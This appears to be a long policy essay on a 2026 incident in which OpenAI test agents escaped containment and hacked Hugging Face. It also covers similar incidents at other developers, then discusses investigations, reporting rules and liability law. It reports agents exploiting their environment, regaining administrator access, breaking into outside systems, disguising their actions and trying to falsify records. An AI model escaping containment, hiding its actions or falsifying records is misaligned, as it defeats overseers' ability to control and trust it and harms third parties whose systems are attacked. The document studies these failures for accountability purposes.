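OpenAI may have helped cause the behaviour. According to Sabin, the company found evidence that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools didn't work. OpenAI's technical report adds that the research model had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access they weren't supposed to have. If somebody had followed up the sighting in late May, OpenAI might have had a safer test and a better-behaved model in July.

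### An ordinary security failure

Security engineers have been the least impressed by the incident as a display of AI capability. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". He points out that OpenAI gave agents in supposedly separate environments access to the same internal service, which could reach the internet. He writes that people who build isolated environments have learned over more than thirty years to expect that something will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage from any one failure.

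Horatau also criticises OpenAI's clean-up in early July, which left behind material that later let another model regain administrator access. This would be a mistake however capable the model was.

OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on "OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Some tests needed outside software and could not have run in a completely sealed environment. That is a fair reason to allow some connection, but a less persuasive reason for weak monitoring. OpenAI turned off safeguards that would have held back the models' scores, but a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't lower scores. OpenAI itself concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

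The containment failure looks like the most avoidable of the three errors. Nobody could have known about the particular flaw that the agents used in July, but security teams usually plan for unknown flaws. Horatau wrote after reading OpenAI's detailed account, which makes any weakness look more obvious than it was. But the principle he relies on is decades old, and he could have stated it before the incident.

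He understates the models' role. Unlike an ordinary intruder, the agents worked in large numbers, didn't tire, and shared everything they learned. His argument still holds for judging OpenAI, because better isolation would have helped even if the company had forecast the agents' behaviour badly.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, spent six days at the company over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

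The investigators received over 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They used these to establish how the attack developed, how many agents joined it and what most of them were trying to do. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, which corrected early reports that they were after the answers.

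The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions and then, after they pointed out gaps in the transcripts, to look at a more complete set. According to Cotra, they discovered on their second-to-last day that the agents had tried to falsify records. If they had left after two days as planned, the public might not know about this, which she regards as one of the most worrying parts of the incident.

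METR acknowledges limits to the investigation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of them. A small share of the relevant activity was missing from the data. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised some of what it was doing. The cases METR found were small and fairly obvious, but a well-hidden one would be hard to find.

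The bigger limit was scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

METR therefore investigated the agents and not the company. It can't say why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, what happened to the internal team's observation in May, or who approved the restart. Whether OpenAI was careless depends on the answers to these questions, and the only public answers so far come from OpenAI.

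OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the METR report, except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except for redactions the report mentions. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response.

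In a footnote, METR admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment during drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is to its credit, but honesty alone can't fix the problem. Unlike air accident investigators, who don't need an invitation, an investigator who depends on one has a reason to be lenient with the developer.

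According to The Decoder, METR had already called for developers to log all such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, deep investigations of the worst. METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. Ideally the developer would also retrain a model without some of that data, to see whether the behaviour goes away. METR accepts that this could take months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

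Such an inquiry could show whether OpenAI's training caused the behaviour, which nobody outside the company can now judge. The inquiry would need trustworthy records. In October, METR argued that developers should protect their logging and monitoring tools as carefully as they protect critical security systems, because AI systems have begun to cover up evidence.

### Other developers' incidents

Sabin notes that within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in tests run by one of its partners. Hinton (2026) writes in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* that in one incident, the model was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because someone had set up the environment wrongly.

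A month later, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 applications for American visas on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

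Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had got into a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and then sent the news to a general inquiries address. OpenAI has apologised.

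These cases could be evidence for or against carelessness. If four competent developers all made similar mistakes, perhaps the danger was hard to see. Or perhaps the whole industry had neglected its test environments, in which case following industry custom is a poor defence. The dates help us choose between these explanations. A developer that lost control of a model in May could say that such incidents were still unusual, but after 21 July everyone knew about the risk. Nineteen of Anthropic's 20 visa applications date from August. They did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic had much more warning that tests with access to the live internet could go wrong.

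The list is probably incomplete because it includes only incidents that developers noticed and disclosed. A company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

### Subpoenas and lawsuits

A state can demand the evidence that OpenAI didn't give METR. In early August, fifteen state attorneys general took the first step by telling OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

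Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. According to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state is investigating whether OpenAI violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. Alabama had also signed a letter from several states demanding that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely. The subpoena is addressed to OpenAI's affiliated companies, board members and employees as well as the main company (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

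California announced its own subpoena of OpenAI a day after news that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware's Department of Justice also subpoenaed OpenAI in November, a year after it approved the company's restructuring as a for-profit, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

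These inquiries can examine the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, but they have drawbacks. Consumer protection law mostly concerns whether a company misled or harmed the public, so a state may collect evidence about a bad forecast and then argue a case about something else. States also tend to keep their findings confidential until they sue. Once people expect a lawsuit, they speak through lawyers, which makes it harder to learn why a tired engineer thought an alarm could wait.

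California sued in November, under laws that don't require it to prove negligence. By early December no court appeared to have decided whether OpenAI had broken any law over the attack. Criminal charges for hacking would be difficult, because the main federal statute covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta note that it is hard to identify anyone who intentionally did so when an AI system acts by itself.

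OpenAI reported the attack to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened its own inquiry. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report it. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but the definition covers deaths and injuries, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches also count.

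### What developers have to report

American law has a similar gap. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires a developer to report that its model has broken out. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027 set the normal deadline at 72 hours. But all three laws use essentially the same narrow definition of a reportable incident, and no breakout so far has clearly met it.

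In October the White House tried to fill the gap with an announcement. President Trump had created a group called the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's name for the most advanced AI, and had signed a nonbinding accord with the leading developers. On 9 October, after Anthropic told the government about the visa applications, the group declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which cites no statute and sets no penalty.

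Within days, three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published more useful guidance, a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Hoefer explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An attack in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving doesn't qualify.

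Under these definitions, OpenAI would have had several events to report before the incident reached Hugging Face's systems. The failed attempt on 8 May to get around restrictions looks like a near-miss. The unauthorised internet access later that month and the takeover of an internal service in June look like control incidents. A government official who received those three reports could have asked why the tests were still running, without needing to forecast anything.

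The agencies also want developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause before restarting. OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the agents' messages, and the company restarted on 7 July without an explanation for them.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't limit how long discovery takes. OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after it noticed something wrong, but the attack had ended six days before that. Anthropic's model sent the false murder tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. In both cases, most of the delay came before discovery. A company with poor monitoring would find fewer incidents and report them all on time. A reporting rule therefore also needs a minimum standard of monitoring, and regulators should ask when the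 incident happened, when the developer detected it and when it told the people affected.

Companies also have a reason to write cautious reports. Hoefer observes that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is very useful for preventing the next incident, but it can also help someone sue the company. In November the White House moved to address this. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reports that the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months. A month earlier it had threatened companies with unspecified consequences.

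Some protection for honest reports makes sense, as aviation has shown. If a company reports within three days, prosecutors shouldn't be able to build their case around its criticism of its own staff. But reporting shouldn't give the company immunity for the underlying conduct, or let it withhold logs because the report mentions them. The federal advice also doesn't address state attorneys general, who have been the most active investigators, so it may not reassure a developer's lawyers much.

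### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor who works inside a company can see a warning when it arrives, instead of reconstructing it weeks later. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

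OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

With such access, an assessor might have heard about the agents' messages in May and asked a difficult question on 7 July. This would depend on the agreed scope, and the scope of METR's August investigation excluded most of what one would need to judge OpenAI's decisions. Redactions are easier to accept, because nobody needs to publish the details of an unpatched vulnerability and an assessor can at least state that something important is missing. A delay could do more harm if it lasted until after the model's release.

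The comparison with bank examiners makes both companies look better than it should. An examiner works for the government, and the bank can't choose a friendlier one. Here the developer chooses its assessors and sets the terms, and METR now depends on good relations with two of the companies it assesses most often.

The government may soon require more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. It also compares three proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two would rely on independent organisations to check the models. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which is much closer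 to how banks are supervised. None has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

### Staff who speak out

Many of the facts that matter in an investigation are things an employee saw but nobody wrote down. An assessor or a state investigator will find them much faster if staff feel free to talk.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI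 says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company under investigation in several states, whose models can break into other people's computers, has good reasons to control sensitive information. An employee could break a sensible rule for admirable reasons. To judge the dismissals fairly, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages to METR, and how OpenAI had treated other staff who shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety.

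The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Someone who watched three colleagues lose their jobs in an argument over contact with an outside evaluator will think carefully before answering that evaluator's questions. This could weaken the agreements OpenAI signed with METR and the other assessors a month later, unless OpenAI makes clear what its staff can tell them.

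SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks when they report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. That list does not include outside assessors such as METR, though a legislature could add accredited ones. Developers could offer similar protection now by stating in their agreements that no employee will be disciplined for answering an assessor's questions truthfully, except where the answer reveals information the assessor does not need to see, such as customers' private data.

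## Who should pay when nobody was careless

A developer may test its model well, forecast its abilities sensibly and take every precaution a careful company would, and the model may still do great damage. Under negligence law, the victims bear the loss unless they have insurance or can find someone else to sue. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, as the owner of a pet tiger does when the tiger bites a neighbour.

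### One release under different rules

Suppose a developer has finished testing a model and has taken every sensible precaution. Releasing the model would earn the company $20 million but carry a 0.5% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm to outsiders, an expected harm of $25 million. The only way to reduce the risk further is to hold the model back.

| Situation | What the developer expects to pay | What it does | Is that the right result? |
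|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing | Releases | No. The average harm exceeds the benefit by $5 million |
| Strict liability, and it can pay in full | $25 million | Holds back | Yes |
| Strict liability, and its assets are $1 billion | $5 million | Releases | No |
| Strict liability, it can pay in full, and the public also gains $10 million | $25 million | Holds back | No. Releasing would have gained $5 million overall |

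In the third row, the company can't lose more than it owns, so it expects to pay only 0.5% of $1 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In the fourth row, the model benefits the public in ways the developer can't charge for, such as free advice that keeps people out of hospital. Strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm while it collects only two-thirds of the benefit.

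The first row assumes that a court looks only at the developer's precautions. Under the Hand formula, a court could call the release itself careless, because giving up $20 million would have avoided $25 million of harm. Whether courts would go that far is one of the main disagreements between Gabriel Weil and Ketan Ramakrishnan, the two law professors who have written most fully on the choice.

### Weil's case for strict liability

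Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer has done the standard tests and someone still uses its model for a huge scam, the developer will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

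Weil thinks this is a poor rule for a field in which nobody yet knows how to make the product safe. The best available practices may not be good enough, and then the responsible choice is to wait. Regulators know too little to say when developers should wait, whereas developers know their own systems. Weil would therefore leave that decision to developers and make them pay for whatever harm they cause. He doesn't expect this to slow AI much unless the expected harm starts to rival the benefits, and in that case he thinks AI should slow down.

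American courts could make AI developers pay for harm they took reasonable care to avoid without a new statute, because courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. The activity must create a highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues that AI fits because its creators admit that they don't know what it can do. Weil considers it clear that training frontier models is uncommon, because it takes so much computing power, and expects courts to focus on the size of the risk. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, also favours using the doctrine, but acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved it for physical injury and damage to property, so a hospital that lost patients'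 records in a hack might have trouble relying on it.

### Charging for disasters that didn't happen

Strict liability alone does nothing about the judgment-proof company in the third row. Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that manages a drug trial, struggles to recruit volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The court would order the company to compensate them and pay punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that the same fault could have caused.

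In the release example, the company can pay $1 billion of a $5 billion disaster. At a 0.5% chance of disaster, the other $4 billion is an expected loss of $20 million. If near misses are ten times as likely as the disaster, the company faces a 5% chance of one, and charging it $400 million each time would recover that $20 million on average. If they are only twice as likely, the charge would have to be $2 billion, more than the company can pay. Weil writes that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with ten they probably wouldn't be enough for the most extreme risks.

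Companies might also respond by preventing the near misses while leaving the catastrophe just as likely. In a forum discussion, Weil agreed that this could happen. He would base the charge on how much the measures that prevent the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. This condition is sensible, but to apply it a court would need a good model of how both kinds of accident happen, and nobody seems to have one.

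Ordinary punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A $400 million charge on top of $2 million in compensation would be 200 times that compensation. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil calls his changes "big asks" of the courts and thinks legislatures are more likely to make them. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness and make the rule known before the first accident, but it couldn't simply override the constitutional limit.

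### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) defends negligence as the main liability rule for frontier developers. His central objection to strict liability (the last row of the table) is that general-purpose models do a great deal of good that their developers never get paid for, and charging developers for every harm will suppress some of that good.

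Ramakrishnan is less worried about companies refusing to release models than about the many smaller decisions that shape what a model will do. For example, a developer has to decide how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the company has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt themselves, it will make the model refuse far too often. Making it pay only when answering was unjustified would align its interests with the public's. Similarly, a model that teaches programming very well will teach a few people who use the skill to steal, and he doubts that any court would make the developer pay for what they take.

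Weil has suggested subsidies to deal with such benefits, and a $10 million subsidy would correct the result in the last row of the table. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not reduce the developer's reason to make the model refuse, and that no legislature could subsidise each useful kind of answer separately. This argument is convincing for everyday uses but weaker against a narrow rule for catastrophes, where there are few decisions and each one is large.

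Ramakrishnan considers such a rule and doubts that anyone can draw its boundary. A model that attacks power grids by itself might count as abnormally dangerous, but a model that finds flaws in code, whether sophisticated or simple, is harder to classify. He also expects dangerous abilities to spread until they are no longer uncommon. A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by basing the rule on the amount of harm done instead of the model's ability, with thresholds like those in SB 53.

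Ramakrishnan thinks, contrary to Weil, that negligence can cover the decision to release a model. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's misaligned behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

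He is probably right about the law, but his point helps victims only when the average harm far exceeds the value of the release. If a release is worth $20 million and the average harm is $25 million, no jury could reliably tell that the harm is greater. In close cases the developer would usually win and the victims would bear the loss.

### Care when the company could go bankrupt

The two rules also have different effects on a company that a disaster would ruin. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. Advanced measures cost $50 million and cut it to 0.5%, and comprehensive measures cost $200 million and cut it to 0.1%.

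Under strict liability, moving from basic to advanced measures costs the developer another $40 million but saves it only $25 million on average, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. So it stays with the basic measures, even though the advanced ones would spare everyone else about $1 billion on average. Under negligence, if courts regard the advanced measures as reasonable care, the extra $40 million frees the developer from its whole expected liability of $50 million, so it will adopt them.

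The same arithmetic shows how little a negligence rule can achieve here. Suppose courts require the comprehensive measures, which are clearly best for society. The developer would have to spend $190 million more than it would on the basic measures to avoid an expected liability of $50 million, so it would do better to keep the basic measures and risk bankruptcy. A negligence rule therefore improves on strict liability only for precautions that are cheap compared with what the company stands to lose.

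### What Ramakrishnan actually concludes

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model does something that would be a crime for a human, such as stealing, he would let the jury infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it was careful. This suits failed forecasts well, because the developer holds the test results and could clear itself if it kept good records.

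In 2024 Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. In this later article, he writes that highly dangerous abilities are emerging and that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. One of his reasons is that a developer already facing ruin may gamble on an even riskier project in the hope of recovering.

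### Insurance, with and without a cap

Compulsory insurance deals with bankruptcy more directly. If the company with $1 billion in assets had to buy $5 billion of cover before releasing its model, an insurer would charge at least $25 million, and the company would hold the model back. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, lists this requirement among the changes that need legislation. The report *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends it for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. Insurance can't replace liability, however, because a company that will never have to pay has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, told California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability.

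The usual model for a capped version is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs American nuclear power. The owner of each plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The industry owes nothing beyond the total of about $16 billion unless Congress decides otherwise. In 2024, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposed something similar for frontier developers. They would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit, nobody else would be liable, and they would have to carry insurance.

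*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can reduce harm as well as pay for it. An insurer with its own money at stake can inspect a developer, charge it more for poor safety work, or refuse to cover it. Trout thinks this is most useful for rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, because markets do little to discourage those and founders tend to be overconfident about them. He recommends one specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owns alone.

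A mutual insurer would give developers a reason to watch one another. It would also produce an outside forecast from someone who loses money by being wrong, which few of the other proposals offer. If a developer told the public its model was harmless while its insurer was charging for a 2% risk, the developer would have to explain the difference.

Trout also records how insurers have failed elsewhere. Some underpriced risks to win business, and some encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. AI risks would be particularly difficult to price because there is no history of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could raise the cost of insurance so much that it hurts the people it is supposed to protect. He leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, so courts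 may well listen to him. His worry is reasonable partly because a single faulty model can injure thousands of people in the same week, and insurers charge heavily to cover claims that arrive together.

A cap on liability makes insurance easier to obtain but weakens the developer's incentive to avoid risky releases. With a cap of $2 billion, the developer in the release example would expect to pay $10 million, so it would release the model, and the victims of a $5 billion accident would be $3 billion short. Weil rejects caps for this reason. He thinks they make sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, and that a cap was acceptable for nuclear power because regulators knew how to make reactors safe. A cap is easier to defend if a regulator has already decided that the release is worth the risk, because the law no longer relies on the threat of liability to deter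 releases that are too risky.

### Contracts and audited standards

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who worked briefly in the White House in 2025, is sceptical of any expansion of liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work?* he grants that its advocates "have a point" about the need for stronger safety incentives. But he thinks that American tort law already burdens business too heavily, and that lawyers would gradually stretch a rule written for catastrophes to cover ordinary accidents. He also doesn't want juries to decide highly technical questions. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* notes that for a long time contracts mostly determined who was liable.

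Contracts work well between a developer and its customers. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model can agree in advance who pays for a wrong diagnosis, and the price will reflect that agreement. Contracts don't help a town whose water supply fails because a stranger used a developer's model to attack it, since the town never had a chance to negotiate. Ball accepts that contracts don't solve catastrophes.

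In 2025 he proposed a different bargain for frontier developers. Private bodies licensed and supervised by the government would audit developers that volunteered and certify those that met their standards. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, took a similar approach and in its first version gave certified developers a defence against some injury claims, but it stalled. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers rely on their models, provided the developers publish technical details and aren't reckless.

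The best argument for a safe harbour is that auditors set the standard of care before an accident, when they don't yet know which model will fail, so hindsight bias can't affect them. A developer that meets the standard knows its legal position and can write a candid forecast without worrying about how it will sound in court.

The standard has to be good, though, and auditors will want developers as clients, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A developer that discovers a danger missing from the checklist would also have little legal reason to act on it. In the release example, a certified developer would act as it does under negligence and leave the $25 million risk with other people. A better version would withdraw the protection from any developer that concealed or ignored a forecast. It could also protect certified developers only from punitive damages and fines, so that they would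 still have to compensate bystanders.

### Which rule rewards looking for danger

A change to the release example shows how each rule affects a developer's willingness to find out what its model can do. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the model has a hidden ability that creates a 5% risk of the $5 billion disaster, and otherwise it is harmless. The average risk is still 0.5%. A $1 million test would show whether the model has the ability. If the developer runs the test and holds the model back when it finds the ability, it has a 90% chance of releasing the model and earning $20 million. Its average gain, after paying for the test, is $17 million.

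| Rule | Average result if it releases without the test | Average result if it tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the court doesn't expect the test | $20 million gain | $17 million gain |
| Negligence, and the court does expect it | $5 million loss | $17 million gain |
| Strict liability, and it can pay in full | $5 million loss | $17 million gain |
| Strict liability, and its assets are $1 billion | $15 million gain | $17 million gain |

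Under strict liability, testing saves money even for the company that can't cover the whole loss. Under negligence, it does so only if a court would blame the company for skipping the test. A court probably would if the test were well known, but the most important tests at the frontier are new, and outsiders may never have heard of them. A developer that suspects what such a test would show is $3 million better off not running it. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from July 2026, also argued that a negligence rule can discourage companies from producing evidence of risk, because that evidence might later be used to prove them negligent.

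Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this and could make another problem worse. Victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. If carelessness no longer matters, disputing that proof becomes the developer's main defence, so it has more reason to avoid creating evidence, perhaps by keeping fewer logs or releasing the model in a form nobody can trace. Under negligence, choosing the untraceable form without a good reason could itself count as careless. Internal warnings would remain a legal risk for the developer under either rule, because they can lead to punitive damages and larger awards.

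Strict liability gives a developer good reason to learn about dangers but little reason to record or share what it learns, so other rules have to supply that reason. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and hadn't taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or hadn't hired independent experts to look for risks of that kind. He would consider making directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had no such experts. These penalties would complement the fines for false statements and missing disclosures, because a developer could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

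### Paying without blame

Someone can pay for harm without having done wrong. Since the 1980s, an American fund has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease it protects against, pays for the fund. Congress set it up because lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Ramakrishnan treats vaccines as a warning of what strict liability can do to a beneficial product. The fund shows that injured people can still be compensated when the law shields manufacturers from most lawsuits.

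By contrast, the July forum post proposed combining payment with punishment. If an AI system committed what would be a crime for a person, the company that deployed it would be criminally liable, whatever its staff had intended. One commenter objected that if his dog bites someone, he should pay for the stitches but not be treated as though he had bitten the victim himself. The author answered that an AI system is more like an employee than a dog. Even so, a conviction publicly condemns the defendant for behaving badly, and it would condemn a careful developer as strongly as a reckless one.

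Separating compensation from punishment would give investigators better information, because engineers have less reason to be guarded about what they missed if victims receive the same compensation whatever an investigation finds. Fines, punitive damages and restrictions on future releases would depend on whether the developer was careless or dishonest. Weil's charge for near misses fits awkwardly into this scheme, because he calls it punitive but would impose it on companies that did nothing blameworthy. A legislature would do better to call it a late insurance premium, which it more closely resembles.

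A developer may still complain that strict liability punishes bad luck. If two companies run identical tests on similar models and only one model causes a disaster, only one company pays. Insurance removes most of this unfairness, because both companies would have paid the same premium in advance for taking the same risk, and the insurer would pay for the damage.

The most defensible arrangement is probably a mixture. Negligence would cover ordinary harms, where Ramakrishnan's concern for useful models is strongest. Strict liability with compulsory insurance would cover catastrophic harm to bystanders, who gain least from a release and can do least to protect themselves. The strict rule would sometimes stop a release that was worth making, as in the last row of the first table. A government confident of the public benefit could then pay part of the premium.

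### Europe's defence for undiscoverable defects

The European Union has chosen something between negligence and strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A court can presume either point if it is likely to be true but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

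A developer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This is close to a defence of irreducible uncertainty, and it is stricter than the negligence standard. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a nearly identical defence in the older directive. It held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice. A published testing method that no developer had adopted could therefore defeat the defence. The relevant period also lasts as long as the developer controls the product. A company that hosts its model and can update it can't rely on what people knew on the release date if researchers discover the danger three months later.

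Courts will have to decide what it means to discover a defect in a model everyone knows is unpredictable. An English court faced a similar question in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), when patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection but had no way to tell which. The judge held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known. If European courts reasoned in the same way, a developer that had announced it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability might lose the defence by being candid. Courts could avoid this by asking whether anyone could have discovered the specific ability, since general doubt about a new model isn't knowledge of a defect.

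The directive deals with missing evidence better than most of the American proposals. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product defective, which makes it risky to keep poor records.

Its coverage is limited, however. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not. They can claim for death, injury and damage to property that they don't use purely for work. They can claim for lost or corrupted data only if they don't use it for work at all. It is also unclear whether helping a criminal makes a model defective. Member states may remove the undiscoverable-defect defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so, and Finland and Luxembourg had rejected it altogether under the old directive.

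### The revival of strict liability in America

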